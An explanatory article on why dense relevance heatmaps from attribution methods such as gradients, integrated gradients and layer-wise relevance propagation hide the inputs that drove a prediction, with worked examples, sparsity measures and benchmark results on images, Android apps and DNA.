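# Why dense relevance heatmaps are hard to read, and how noise hides what drove a prediction

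## What a relevance heatmap is and how it is computed

A relevance heatmap is a picture of how much each part of an input counted towards one prediction of a machine-learning model. The input may be a photograph, a sentence, a medical scan or a stretch of DNA. Researchers use these heatmaps to check what a model relies on, since this cannot be read off directly from the millions of weights in a deep neural network.

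*Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) includes heatmaps of both photographs and DNA sequences. For the photographs, the researchers used VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and coloured pixels red where they counted for the predicted class and blue where they counted against it. For the DNA sequences, which are 250 bases long, the heatmap is a logo plot, a row of letters in which the height of each A, C, G or T shows its score. The sequences were synthetic, so the researchers knew beforehand which short patterns, called motifs, determined the correct class.

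In both kinds of map, the few inputs that decided the prediction can be scattered among many whose small scores reflect nothing important. With a photograph, a reader can find the object and judge whether the red falls on it. That check is usually impossible with a real genome, because nobody has marked the motifs.

### The terms

An attribution method scores each input feature for its part in one prediction of a trained model. These scores are called relevance scores, and a heatmap shows all the scores for one input as colours or heights in the layout of that input. A feature here means one number that the model takes in. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A sequence of 250 bases has 1,000, because the usual encoding (one-hot) gives each position four numbers, a 1 for the base that is there and a 0 for each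 of the others.

The scores apply to only one input. A feature that affects the prediction for one photograph may not affect it for another, even though the model has not changed.

A driver is a feature whose change would substantially change the model's prediction for this input. A non-zero score on any other feature is spurious relevance, or noise. This definition is imprecise because a feature can be changed in many ways. An experimenter can blacken a pixel, blur it or replace it with a pixel from elsewhere, and each change may affect the prediction by a different amount. The problem is worse for DNA because a base can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can be dimmed. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues left tests that alter features out of their DNA experiments for that reason.

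Faithfulness is how well the relevance scores match what the model uses. The common test, pixel-flipping, alters features from most to least relevant and tracks how fast the predicted class's score falls. A steep early fall suggests that the heatmap is faithful. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) distrust the test in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because an image with altered pixels can look unlike anything in the training data, which may be enough to lower the score.

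Plausibility is how well a heatmap matches what a person expects to see, regardless of what the model does, so it can differ from faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method put relevance on the leaf as well as the insect. Someone who drew a box around the butterfly and counted only the relevance inside it would mark the leaf as an error, even though the network may well have used the leaf.

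### Gradients

The methods below all explain a single number, f(x), usually the predicted class's raw score before the network converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. A probability, unlike this score, can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A single neuron is enough to compare the methods. In this example, it has three inputs with activations 1, 2 and 1 and weights 2, 0.5 and −1. It has no bias term and uses a ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Each input contributes its activation times its weight, so the contributions are 2, 1 and −1, and the output is 2.

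The simplest score is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature:

Rᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to draw what they called a saliency map. They start from a linear model, where the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one photograph a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A single backward pass computes all of these weights. For the example neuron, the gradient is just the list of weights, 2, 0.5 and −1, and does not depend on the activations.

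Multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature brings them back:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input, and for the example neuron it gives 2, 1 and −1. The input with weight −1 ranks above the input with weight 0.5 by gradient size, but after the multiplication their values are equal in size and opposite in sign.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) describe this as the difference between sensitivity (how the output would respond to a change) and decomposition (how the existing output divides among the features). In their example, a photograph of a scooter, a map of squared or absolute gradients is much noisier than a decomposition of the same prediction and has large values on the empty street. They explain that painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the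 scooter score. The gradient therefore measures sensitivity correctly there, but it does not show which features of this photograph produced the score.

In the DNA input, three of the four numbers at every position are zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore gives non-zero values for at most 250 of the 1,000 features, while the plain gradient can be non-zero for all of them.

### Integrated gradients

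Both scores fail where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though x alone raised the output to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images they suggest a black picture and for text a vector of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

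Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over a number of points along the line. For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5, the distance is 2 and the score is 1. That is exactly the change in the output, and it is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

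Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Flatness also makes it harder to say which inputs drove a prediction. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, so testing them one at a time identifies neither as a driver. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zeros, assign 0.5 to each input, which seems fair because either input alone is enough to produce the full output.

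The scores depend on the choice of baseline. Against a black image, a black pixel scores exactly zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the object in the photograph is black. For DNA, there is no obvious blank sequence to use. Shrikumar and colleagues, whose method DeepLIFT also compares an input with a reference, got sensible results from either the background frequencies of the four bases or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. They also point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros, so it depends on a baseline even when none is stated.

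### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score itself and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. The plainest version, LRP-0, divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed when the network made its prediction:

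Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to neuron k in the layer above, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons that feed k. A neuron that feeds several others collects a share of relevance from each. By the conservation rule, the relevance in every layer, including the scores of the input features, adds up to the same total, f(x).

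In the example neuron, the contributions 2, 1 and −1 add up to 2, so an output relevance of 2 splits into 2 × 2/2 = 2, 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 2 × (−1)/2 = −1. The third input gets negative relevance because it lowered the output.

Weak contributions get a share too. Add a fourth input with activation 0.1 and weight 0.2, and the output rises to 2.02, of which 0.02 goes back to the newcomer. The formula has no threshold below which a share becomes zero. A neuron in a fully connected layer can have thousands of inputs, and every one of them that is active and has a non-zero weight receives something, which it then divides in turn. (The pruned LRP of Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues cuts off the smallest shares at each layer.)

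Conservation constrains only the sum of the relevance scores. The scores 2, 1 and −1 add up to 2, but their absolute values add up to 4, so a map can hold much more colour than its total would imply. Different sets of scores can also satisfy the rule. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a scheme that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the example neuron, it gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 2 even though the opposing input now has a positive score.

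For the example neuron, LRP-0 and gradient times input gave the same three numbers, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would give them as well. LRP-0 and gradient times input agree in any ReLU network without biases. Shrikumar and colleagues credit this result to two 2016 papers, one of their own and one by Kindermans and colleagues, which showed that the original LRP rules equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor, leaving aside adjustments for numerical stability. At the output, the gradient is 1, so relevance equals activation times gradient. If the same holds for each neuron k in a layer, its relevance is aₖgₖ, where gₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to k. Without a bias, the denominator in the LRP-0 formula is aₖ for any active neuron, so it cancels, and neuron j in the layer below receives aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ, where the sum runs over the active neurons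 above it. That sum is the gradient at j, so the relevance of j is also activation times gradient, and the step repeats down to the input.

If the denominator includes the bias, the scores still match gradient times input, but part of the relevance goes to the bias, so the feature scores no longer add up to f(x). Leaving the bias out keeps the sum equal to f(x), but the scores no longer match gradient times input. The amount assigned to the bias can be large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 11 it outputs 1, but gradient times input assigns 11 to the input and −10 to the bias.

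LRP-0 follows the gradient so closely that it shares the gradient's faults in deep networks. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues advise using it only for simple functions such as the topmost layers. Most published LRP heatmaps of photographs mix several rules. One of them, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator, which pushes the relevance of weakly contributing neurons towards zero. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) still list LRP and integrated gradients among the important methods for explaining a single prediction.

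### From scores to colours

None of these formulas determines how to draw the result. Bach and colleagues say only that the scores can be mapped to a colour space, and they set visualisation aside. Whoever draws the heatmap must still make several decisions, each of which changes the picture.

A heatmap shows one colour per pixel, so each pixel's three channel scores must be combined into one. Suppose one pixel has channel scores of 3, −2 and −1 and its neighbour has 1, 1 and 1. Summing the channels gives the first pixel 0 and the neighbour 3. Simonyan and colleagues instead took the largest absolute value across the channels, which gives the first pixel 3 and the neighbour 1. The two maps would therefore highlight different pixels. Unlike taking the largest absolute value, summing preserves the total that conservation or completeness guarantees.

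Taking absolute values erases the difference between evidence for the class and evidence against it. It also makes a map look busier than a signed one when shrunk to fit a page, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Adjacent scores of 0.1 and −0.1 average to zero on a signed map but to 0.1 on a map of absolute values.

The scores are then scaled for display. Dividing each score by the largest makes the strongest pixel fully bright, whether it scored 10 or 0.01, so two maps scaled this way don't show which had the larger scores. One extreme value can also make every other pixel faint, so many plotting routines clip the scores, treating everything above some cap as equal to the cap. If one pixel scores 10, a few dozen score 1 and thousands score 0.1, dividing by the maximum gives the thousands one per cent of full colour. They become invisible, and the map looks clean, with a single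 bright point. A cap of 0.5 gives them twenty per cent, enough to cover the picture in speckle, and makes the pixel that scored 10 look the same as those that scored 1.

The scores are the same in both pictures. The plotting code can make a heatmap look tidy or messy, so researchers who want to know how widely relevance is spread calculate it from the scores, using measures such as the Gini index, rather than judging by eye.

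## How relevance spread over many inputs buries the few that matter

Density is a property of the scores alone. To measure it, take the absolute value of each relevance score and divide it by the sum of all the absolute values. This gives every feature a share of the total:

pᵢ = |Rᵢ| / Σⱼ |Rⱼ|

A map is dense if many features have similar shares of the total relevance, and sparse if a few features have nearly all of it. The scores alone don't show which of them are noise, so finding out requires examining the model itself.

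A dense map can be correct. Suppose a model tells day from night by the average brightness of a photograph. Every pixel contributes a tiny, roughly equal amount, so an accurate heatmap is nearly uniform. No single pixel drives the prediction, because changing one hardly moves the average, but a large patch of sky does. A sparse map can also be wrong, because it could put all its relevance on one corner pixel even if the model didn't use that pixel.

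### Measuring the spread

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income, and it works in the same way for relevance. With the absolute scores of n features sorted from smallest to largest, and |R|₍ₖ₎ as the k-th of them, the index is:

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|R|₍ₖ₎ / Σⱼ |Rⱼ|) × (n − k + ½) / n

The Gini index of the relevance scores is 0 when all n features have equal scores and 1 − 1/n when one feature has all the relevance. If the scores take only two values, the index equals the high-scoring features' share of the total relevance minus their share of the number of features.

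*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) checked fifteen measures against six properties that a sparsity measure should have, and only the Gini index had all six. One property, Rising Tide, requires the measure to fall when every value rises by the same amount. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) writes it as S(α + b) < S(b), where S is the measure, b the list of values and α a positive constant. A faint layer of noise over a whole heatmap raises every value in this way, so the Gini index falls.

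Another of the six, called Babies, requires the measure to rise when someone adds zeros to the list. This can mislead in genomics. Gradient times input leaves at least 750 of the 1,000 features of a 250-base sequence at zero, so the Gini index over all 1,000 features is 1 − 250/1,000, or 0.75, even if all 250 bases have the same score. Computed over the 250 positions, the index is 0.

Entropy summarises the same shares in another way:

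H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is easier to interpret because it is an effective number of features. If ten features have equal scores and the rest have zero, e^H is 10.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, use a curve that they call the mass around zero. They scale the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and build a normalised histogram h of them. For each r from 0 to 1, the curve gives the fraction of features whose scaled score lies between −r and r:

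MAZ(r) = ∫₋ᵣʳ h(x) dx

For a sparse map, the curve rises steeply near zero and then stays flat. The area under the curve is higher for sparser maps and can't exceed 1.

### Ten drivers among a thousand features

Suppose a map of 1,000 features gives a score of 1 to each of the 10 features that drove the prediction and a score of 0.05 to each of the other 990. Each noise score is a twentieth of a driver's score, but the noise adds up to 49.5, while the drivers add up to 10. The drivers therefore have 16.8% of the total relevance (10/59.5). The table compares this map with one that has no noise and one that has the same 10 drivers among 100,000 features.

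| | 1,000 features, others score 0 | 1,000 features, others score 0.05 | 100,000 features, others score 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' share of relevance | 100% | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| Gini index | 0.99 | 0.158 | 0.002 |
| Effective features (e^H) | 10 | 719 | about 99,600 |
| Area under mass around zero | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The noise turns a very sparse map into a very dense one, as measured by the Gini index and the entropy. The area under the mass-around-zero curve hardly changes, and even rises slightly when the input grows to 100,000 features, because it equals 1 minus the average absolute scaled score. Scores of 0.05 keep that average low however many of them there are, even when their total far exceeds the drivers'. The area is useful for judging how many features look important, but much less useful for judging how much of the relevance is on the drivers.

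The drivers in this example are still easy to find, because any cut-off between 0.05 and 1 picks out all ten. Constant noise becomes a problem when people add up scores to compare genes or image regions. A region of 100 features with one driver totals 5.95. A region of 120 features with no driver totals 6, so it ranks higher only because it is larger.

### How noise outranks a driver

Real noise scores vary, and some are large by chance. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and a driver scores 3σ. Each noise score then has a probability of 0.00135 of exceeding the driver's. On average, 1.35 of every 1,000 noise features score higher than the driver, which amounts to about 1,350 in a million.

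An analyst who inspects the ten highest-scoring features will almost certainly find the driver among 1,000 features and almost certainly miss it among a million, even though the driver's score and the quality of the attribution method are the same in both cases. For a photograph with 150,528 features, about 200 noise scores would be higher than the driver's. Ranking by absolute value doubles the number of noise scores above the driver's, because large negative scores then count too.

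As an input grows, noise hides weak and middling drivers long before it hides the strongest ones. A driver must score about 3.1σ among 1,000 features, or 4.75σ among a million, for fewer than one noise score, on average, to exceed it. A thousandfold larger input therefore requires a driver only about 1.5 times as strong.

This calculation assumes that the noise scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the driver's score is exact. Correlation between noise scores does not change the average number that outrank the driver, which is still 1.35 among 1,000 features, but it can make high scores cluster. Suppose the 1,000 noise features form 100 blocks of ten, and all the features in a block share one score. The chance that any noise feature outranks the driver drops from 74% to 13%, but when it happens, at least ten do. If those ten are neighbouring pixels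 or bases, they can look like a small object or a motif.

Unequal variance pushes more noise scores above the driver. If ten of the 1,000 noise features have a standard deviation of 3σ, an average of 1.6 of those ten will score above the driver, more than from the other 990 combined. The shape of the distribution matters more when the driver is strong. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation produces extreme values more often, so about 7 noise scores in 1,000 exceed 3σ. With a million noise features, an average of 0.29 score above a 5σ driver under the normal distribution, compared with 425 under the Laplace distribution.

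The driver's score is also likely to be imprecise. If it varies around 3σ with a standard deviation of σ, an average of 17 noise features in 1,000 outrank it, compared with 1.35 when the score is fixed at 3σ.

Correlation between features causes a different problem from correlation between their noise scores. If two columns of a table carry the same information, a model can use either one or split its weight between them, and retraining may change which it uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once under such collinearity. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on data with known answers. They report that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did, and that quality fell as the number of features grew.

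### Why a cut-off does not solve the problem

Hiding every score below a threshold doesn't change how the features rank. If a noise feature scores higher than a feature that drove the prediction, any threshold low enough to keep the driving feature also keeps the noise feature.

Suppose ten of 1,000 features drove a prediction, five with relevance scores of 6σ and five with scores of 2σ, while the scores of the other 990 are normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A cut-off at 3σ keeps the five strong drivers and one or two noise features, but discards the five weak drivers. A cut-off just under 2σ keeps all ten drivers but also admits 22 or 23 noise features, so more than two-thirds of the selection is noise. With the same ten drivers among a million features, the lower cut-off would admit more than 22,000 noise features.

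Finding the inputs that weakly influenced a prediction takes information that a single ranking doesn't contain. For example, a biologist might check whether the same short pattern scores highly in many different DNA sequences.

### An Android app with 14 relevant instructions, or 2,048

Warnecke and colleagues studied explanations for four security systems built on neural networks. One of them, DAMD, detects malicious Android apps from their raw bytecode, the low-level instructions that the phone executes. Each instruction is a feature, and the largest apps in the dataset have more than half a million features.

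For one malicious app, Warnecke and colleagues scaled the scores of two attribution methods, LRP and LEMNA, to between −1 and 1 and counted the features above 0.2. LRP left 14 instructions for an analyst to examine, while LEMNA, which was designed for security applications, left 2,048. LEMNA treats the model as a black box. It randomly alters the input many times and fits a mixture of linear models to the resulting predictions, with a constraint that pushes neighbouring features towards similar weights. In the code excerpt printed in the paper, LEMNA marked every instruction as relevant.

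The cut-off of 0.2 is arbitrary and this is a single app, but the averages over the dataset show the same pattern. The comparison covered six methods, including two other black-box methods, LIME and SHAP, which alter the input at random and fit a linear model to the results. LIME weights the altered copies by their similarity to the original, while SHAP chooses the weights so that the scores approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

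A short list of instructions is useful only if it contains the right ones, so Warnecke and colleagues also ran a version of pixel-flipping in which they replaced the highest-scoring instructions with ones that do nothing. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better.

| Method | Sparsity on DAMD (area under mass around zero, higher is sparser) | Removal test on DAMD (area, lower is better) |
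|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.999 | 0.499 |
| LRP | 0.964 | 0.504 |
| Input gradient | 0.949 | 0.858 |
| LIME | 0.833 | 0.919 |
| SHAP | 0.713 | 0.966 |
| LEMNA | 0.625 | 0.983 |

The input gradient is almost as sparse as LRP, but removing the instructions it ranks highest changed the prediction far less than removing LRP's did. Warnecke and colleagues point out that sparsity and accuracy are separate requirements, and an explanation needs both.

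Even the figure of 0.999 for integrated gradients allows a lot of faint relevance. In an app with 520,000 features, it would mean an average scaled score of 0.001, for a total of 520. Fourteen features with the maximum score of 1 would make up less than 3% of that total. An analyst reading down a ranked list would still notice them, but one adding up the relevance of whole sections of code would not.

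The same measures matter less for another of the four systems, which detects malicious PDF files. It uses only 135 features, so an analyst can read the scores one by one.

### Planted objects and sounds

The removal test doesn't show which features an attribution method should have found, so researchers also test methods on data in which they have planted the important features themselves. An early benchmark of this kind, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), found that some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted simple shapes in images of 4,096 pixels and compared sixteen methods. Irrelevant background pixels often received high scores, and simple edge filters, which don't use the model, sometimes located the shapes better than the attribution methods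 did.

In *ChaosMining*, Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) varied the model, the method and the noise, by which they mean irrelevant input features rather than spurious scores. They pasted a 32-by-32-pixel picture of an object into a 224-by-224-pixel background and trained networks to name the object, so only 2% of the pixels were relevant to the answer. The background was either random noise or a photograph of flowers, and the object was either in the centre or at a random position.

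To score a heatmap, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the object has, drew the smallest rectangle around them and computed its overlap with the true square. The overlap is the area that the two have in common divided by the area that they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network that named between 82% and 88% of the objects correctly:

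| Background | Position of object | Input gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Centre | 0.656 | 0.326 | 0.457 | 0.682 |
| Random noise | Random | 0.681 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.334 |
| Flowers | Centre | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.863 |
| Flowers | Random | 0.675 | 0.565 | 0.613 | 0.417 |

Integrated gradients did worst where the background was random and the object moved about, with an overlap of 0.207. However, a single stray pixel can sharply lower this measure. If 1,023 of the 1,024 selected pixels lie inside a central object and one lies in the corner of the picture, the rectangle grows to 128 by 128 pixels and the overlap drops to 0.06. Shi and colleagues smoothed the heatmaps beforehand, which removes some isolated pixels. The low scores therefore show that some noise ranked near the top, but not how much.

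Feature ablation, which blanks out parts of the input and records the change in the output, did best on central objects and lost about half its score when the objects moved. Shi and colleagues suggest that working with patches helps it cope with structured backgrounds, but the patch layout may be a simpler explanation for much of the result. They divided each picture into a seven-by-seven grid of square patches, so the middle patch coincided exactly with an object in the centre, while an object at a random position usually straddled several patches.

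The input gradient was the most consistent method for this network, although it had done poorly in the removal test on Android apps. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to integrated gradients, because Shi and colleagues approximated the integral with only ten steps, while Warnecke and colleagues used 64, and 256 for one of their systems.

All four methods did better on flower backgrounds than on random noise when the object was in the centre. Clark and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with more false positives when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. The two benchmarks use different backgrounds, objects and networks, so neither result shows which kind of background is harder in general.

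For sound, Shi and colleagues built ten-channel recordings, with a spoken command in one channel and random noise or rainforest animal calls in the other nine. They added up the absolute scores in each channel and divided by the total, so an even spread would give the speech channel 0.1. A convolutional network recognised 81% of the commands against random noise. For this network, the speech channel scored 0.641 with the input gradient, 0.539 with feature ablation, 0.297 with DeepLIFT and 0.258 with integrated gradients. If these figures are shares of relevance, integrated gradients put almost three-quarters of it on the channels without the command.

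Their remaining tests used mathematical formulas in which one to ten numbers determined the answer. The default set-up added 100 irrelevant numbers. The input gradient again picked out the right features most often, but integrated gradients came closest to the correct values, which Shi and colleagues could calculate from the formulas. So a method can estimate contributions well overall and still be worse at ranking the relevant features above the irrelevant ones.

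Heatmaps can also score poorly in such tests because the network hasn't learned to use the object, in which case a faithful heatmap wouldn't highlight it. A vision transformer, another kind of image-recognition network, correctly identified only 25% of objects placed at random positions against random noise, and no attribution method reached an overlap above 0.08.

### Smaller tests with more certain answers

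Some recent benchmarks remove this ambiguity. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses hand-built models whose weights determine the correct scores relative to a chosen baseline. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes a test for language models that work on code. The researchers insert an irrelevant sentence into a prompt, keep only the cases in which the sentence doesn't affect the model's output, and measure how much relevance it receives. They don't judge the original parts of the prompt, because a low score there might be correct.

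*AGOP-IxG* (2026) covers tabular data. Its synthetic tables have 20 columns, most of them pure noise, and no single method did best on every table.

These tests achieve certainty only by staying small. The prompts in the software study have at most 12 features, because the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. Alkhonini and Fkih found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features. Among 20 noise features with normally distributed scores, only 0.03 on average would exceed 3σ. A method can therefore do well on a 20-column table and still bury the feature that drove the prediction when that same feature is one of 100,000.

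### Planted motifs in DNA

DNA models take inputs long enough for this problem to appear. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) generated random sequences of 500 bases and planted motifs in the central 100. In one dataset, each positive sequence contained the motif of the protein TAL1, the motif of GATA1, or both. They also removed backgrounds that contained a motif by chance. The GATA motif is only six bases long, so more than 12% of random backgrounds would include a perfect copy.

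They trained a standard convolutional network on this dataset and scored the same five sequences with three methods: integrated gradients; DeepLIFTShap, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several references; and in silico mutagenesis, which replaces each base in turn and records how the output changes. In all three sets of plots, peaks elsewhere in the sequence make it hard to tell where the motif is, let alone which letters it consists of. The methods even give conflicting results on whether the true motif counted for or against the prediction.

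Two methods can give the same input scores of opposite sign without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements between methods to their different assumptions, such as the reference input. For the function f(x) = x at x = 1, a reference of 0 gives a score of 1 and a reference of 2 gives a score of −1. Both scores are correct, but they compare x with different references, so a biologist who doesn't know the reference can't tell which comparison a plot shows.

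The plots are weak evidence on their own. They cover five sequences, and Tseng and colleagues use them to motivate ARGMINN, a new kind of network designed so that motifs can be read from its weights. They describe the standard network as near-perfect on test data, but their results table lists a standard network with 83.8% accuracy on this dataset. If the plots come from a network with that accuracy, some of the blur may be due to motifs it learned imperfectly.

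Their counts of discovered motifs are more informative. Biologists often pass relevance scores to MoDISco, a program that cuts out high-scoring stretches from many sequences and groups similar ones into motifs. From DeepLIFTShap scores on the TAL1 and GATA1 data, it recovered both planted motifs, but it returned the first ten times and the second three times, along with seven patterns that matched neither. Combining many sequences can therefore recover motifs that are hard to see in any one of them, although some of the noise still appears as false motifs. On real measurements of open DNA in a leukaemia cell line, 41 patterns matched no known relevant motif, though some of those may be genuine motifs that nobody has catalogued.

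Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, tested attribution methods on real DNA. Their network predicts whether a cell starts building a protein at a given point in a sequence. They changed one base at a time in 1,195 human sequences, each 203 bases long, that the network had correctly classified as start sites. The change reversed the prediction in 18,682 of the 717,000 resulting sequences. In those sequences, the mutated base is a driver in the strict sense that changing it back restores the original prediction.

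They then checked whether the highest score in each mutated sequence fell on the mutated codon, the three bases that specify one building block of the protein. For mutations in a short region around the start site, a top score anywhere in that region counted as a match. LRP found 45.1% of the mutations, integrated gradients 44.3% and a version of SHAP only 7.0%.

The average for LRP combines two very different results. When the mutation created a stop codon, which ends the protein early, LRP gave it the highest score in 97.9% of cases. For other mutations after the start site, it did so in 3.3% of cases, compared with about 1.5% for a random guess. Ozbulak and colleagues do not explain the gap, but they suspect it depends on how well the network performs. Part of the gap may come from the test, which counts a driver with the second-highest score as a miss. Some sequences may also have been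 close to the network's decision threshold, where even a small change reverses the prediction. The mutated base would then drive the prediction but score lower than bases that contribute more to the output.

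## Where the small spurious scores come from

Most attribution methods for neural networks rely on gradients, which describe only how the output responds to a tiny change at one exact input. Features that don't matter can receive scores because the gradient at that input differs from the gradient nearby, or because it has components in directions in which real data never vary. Some layers also pass gradients back unevenly. Some small scores may accurately reflect irrelevant features that the network carries forward, but gradients would produce noise even if it carried none.

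### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. Their simplest test case was a network that takes one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changes gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembles white noise, so the gradient at one input gives almost no information about the gradient at the next.

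The rate of this decay follows from counting paths. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is a sum over all paths from that neuron to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and zero otherwise, because an inactive ReLU has zero gradient. In an untrained network the weights are random and average zero, so the products for different paths are uncorrelated. Two inputs therefore have similar gradients only to the extent that they share active paths.

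Suppose each input activates half of the neurons in every layer. If the two halves are independent, a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs, which is half of those active for either one. Each layer then halves the share of active paths that the inputs have in common, and after L layers the correlation between their gradients is

correlation = (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

For 24 layers, this is about 6 in 100 million.

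The correlation between the two inputs' gradients decays more slowly in residual networks such as ResNet-50, because skip connections add a block's input to its output. The part of the gradient that travels through a skip connection is the same for both inputs. In the simplest residual network, each layer multiplies the correlation by 3/4 instead of 1/2, which still leaves 0.001 after 24 layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values over a batch of inputs, slows the decay, leaving a correlation of roughly 1/(β√L) after L layers, where β is a factor applied to each layer's output before the addition. For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1 and 0.1 when β is 1.

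*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) cites shattering as one reason heatmaps are noisy, and attributes the irregularity of gradients to training. The theorem doesn't support the second claim, because it applies to random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network trains.

The theorem also compares one neuron's gradients at two inputs, while a heatmap shows the gradients for many pixels at one input. In a fully connected network with random weights, neighbouring pixels feed into separate weights, so their gradients are uncorrelated at any depth, even with a single hidden layer. Shattering is therefore not needed to explain a speckled heatmap from such a network.

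Shattering is more relevant to whether two similar photographs get similar maps, which depends on how many active neurons they share. If two near-identical photographs shared 98% of their active neurons in every layer instead of half, the same calculation would give a correlation of 0.98²⁴, or 0.62. The assumption of independent halves also fails in deep networks without skip connections or batch normalisation, where most neurons in the late layers are either always active or always inactive, so gradients in these networks should shatter less than the formula predicts.

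### Slopes that change within an invisible distance

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) studied a trained network instead. They gradually added a fixed pattern of noise, too faint to see, to a photograph and plotted the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest gradient in the picture. The pixel's score therefore depended on which of these indistinguishable images the heatmap was computed for.

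Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

M is the ordinary gradient map, n is the number of copies and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. If the fluctuations in the copies are independent, averaging 50 copies reduces their standard deviation to 14% of the original, and averaging 200 reduces it only to 7%.

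This added noise is at least ten times stronger than the invisible noise in the single-pixel plot, so SmoothGrad averages over a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which the derivatives fluctuated. This also blurs real properties of the function. Take f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) and σ = 0.15. At x = 0.55 the gradient is correctly 1, but 37% of the noisy copies fall below 0.5, where the gradient is 0, so SmoothGrad lowers the score to 0.63. At x = 0.45 a small change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is correctly 0, but SmoothGrad gives a relevance score of 0.37.

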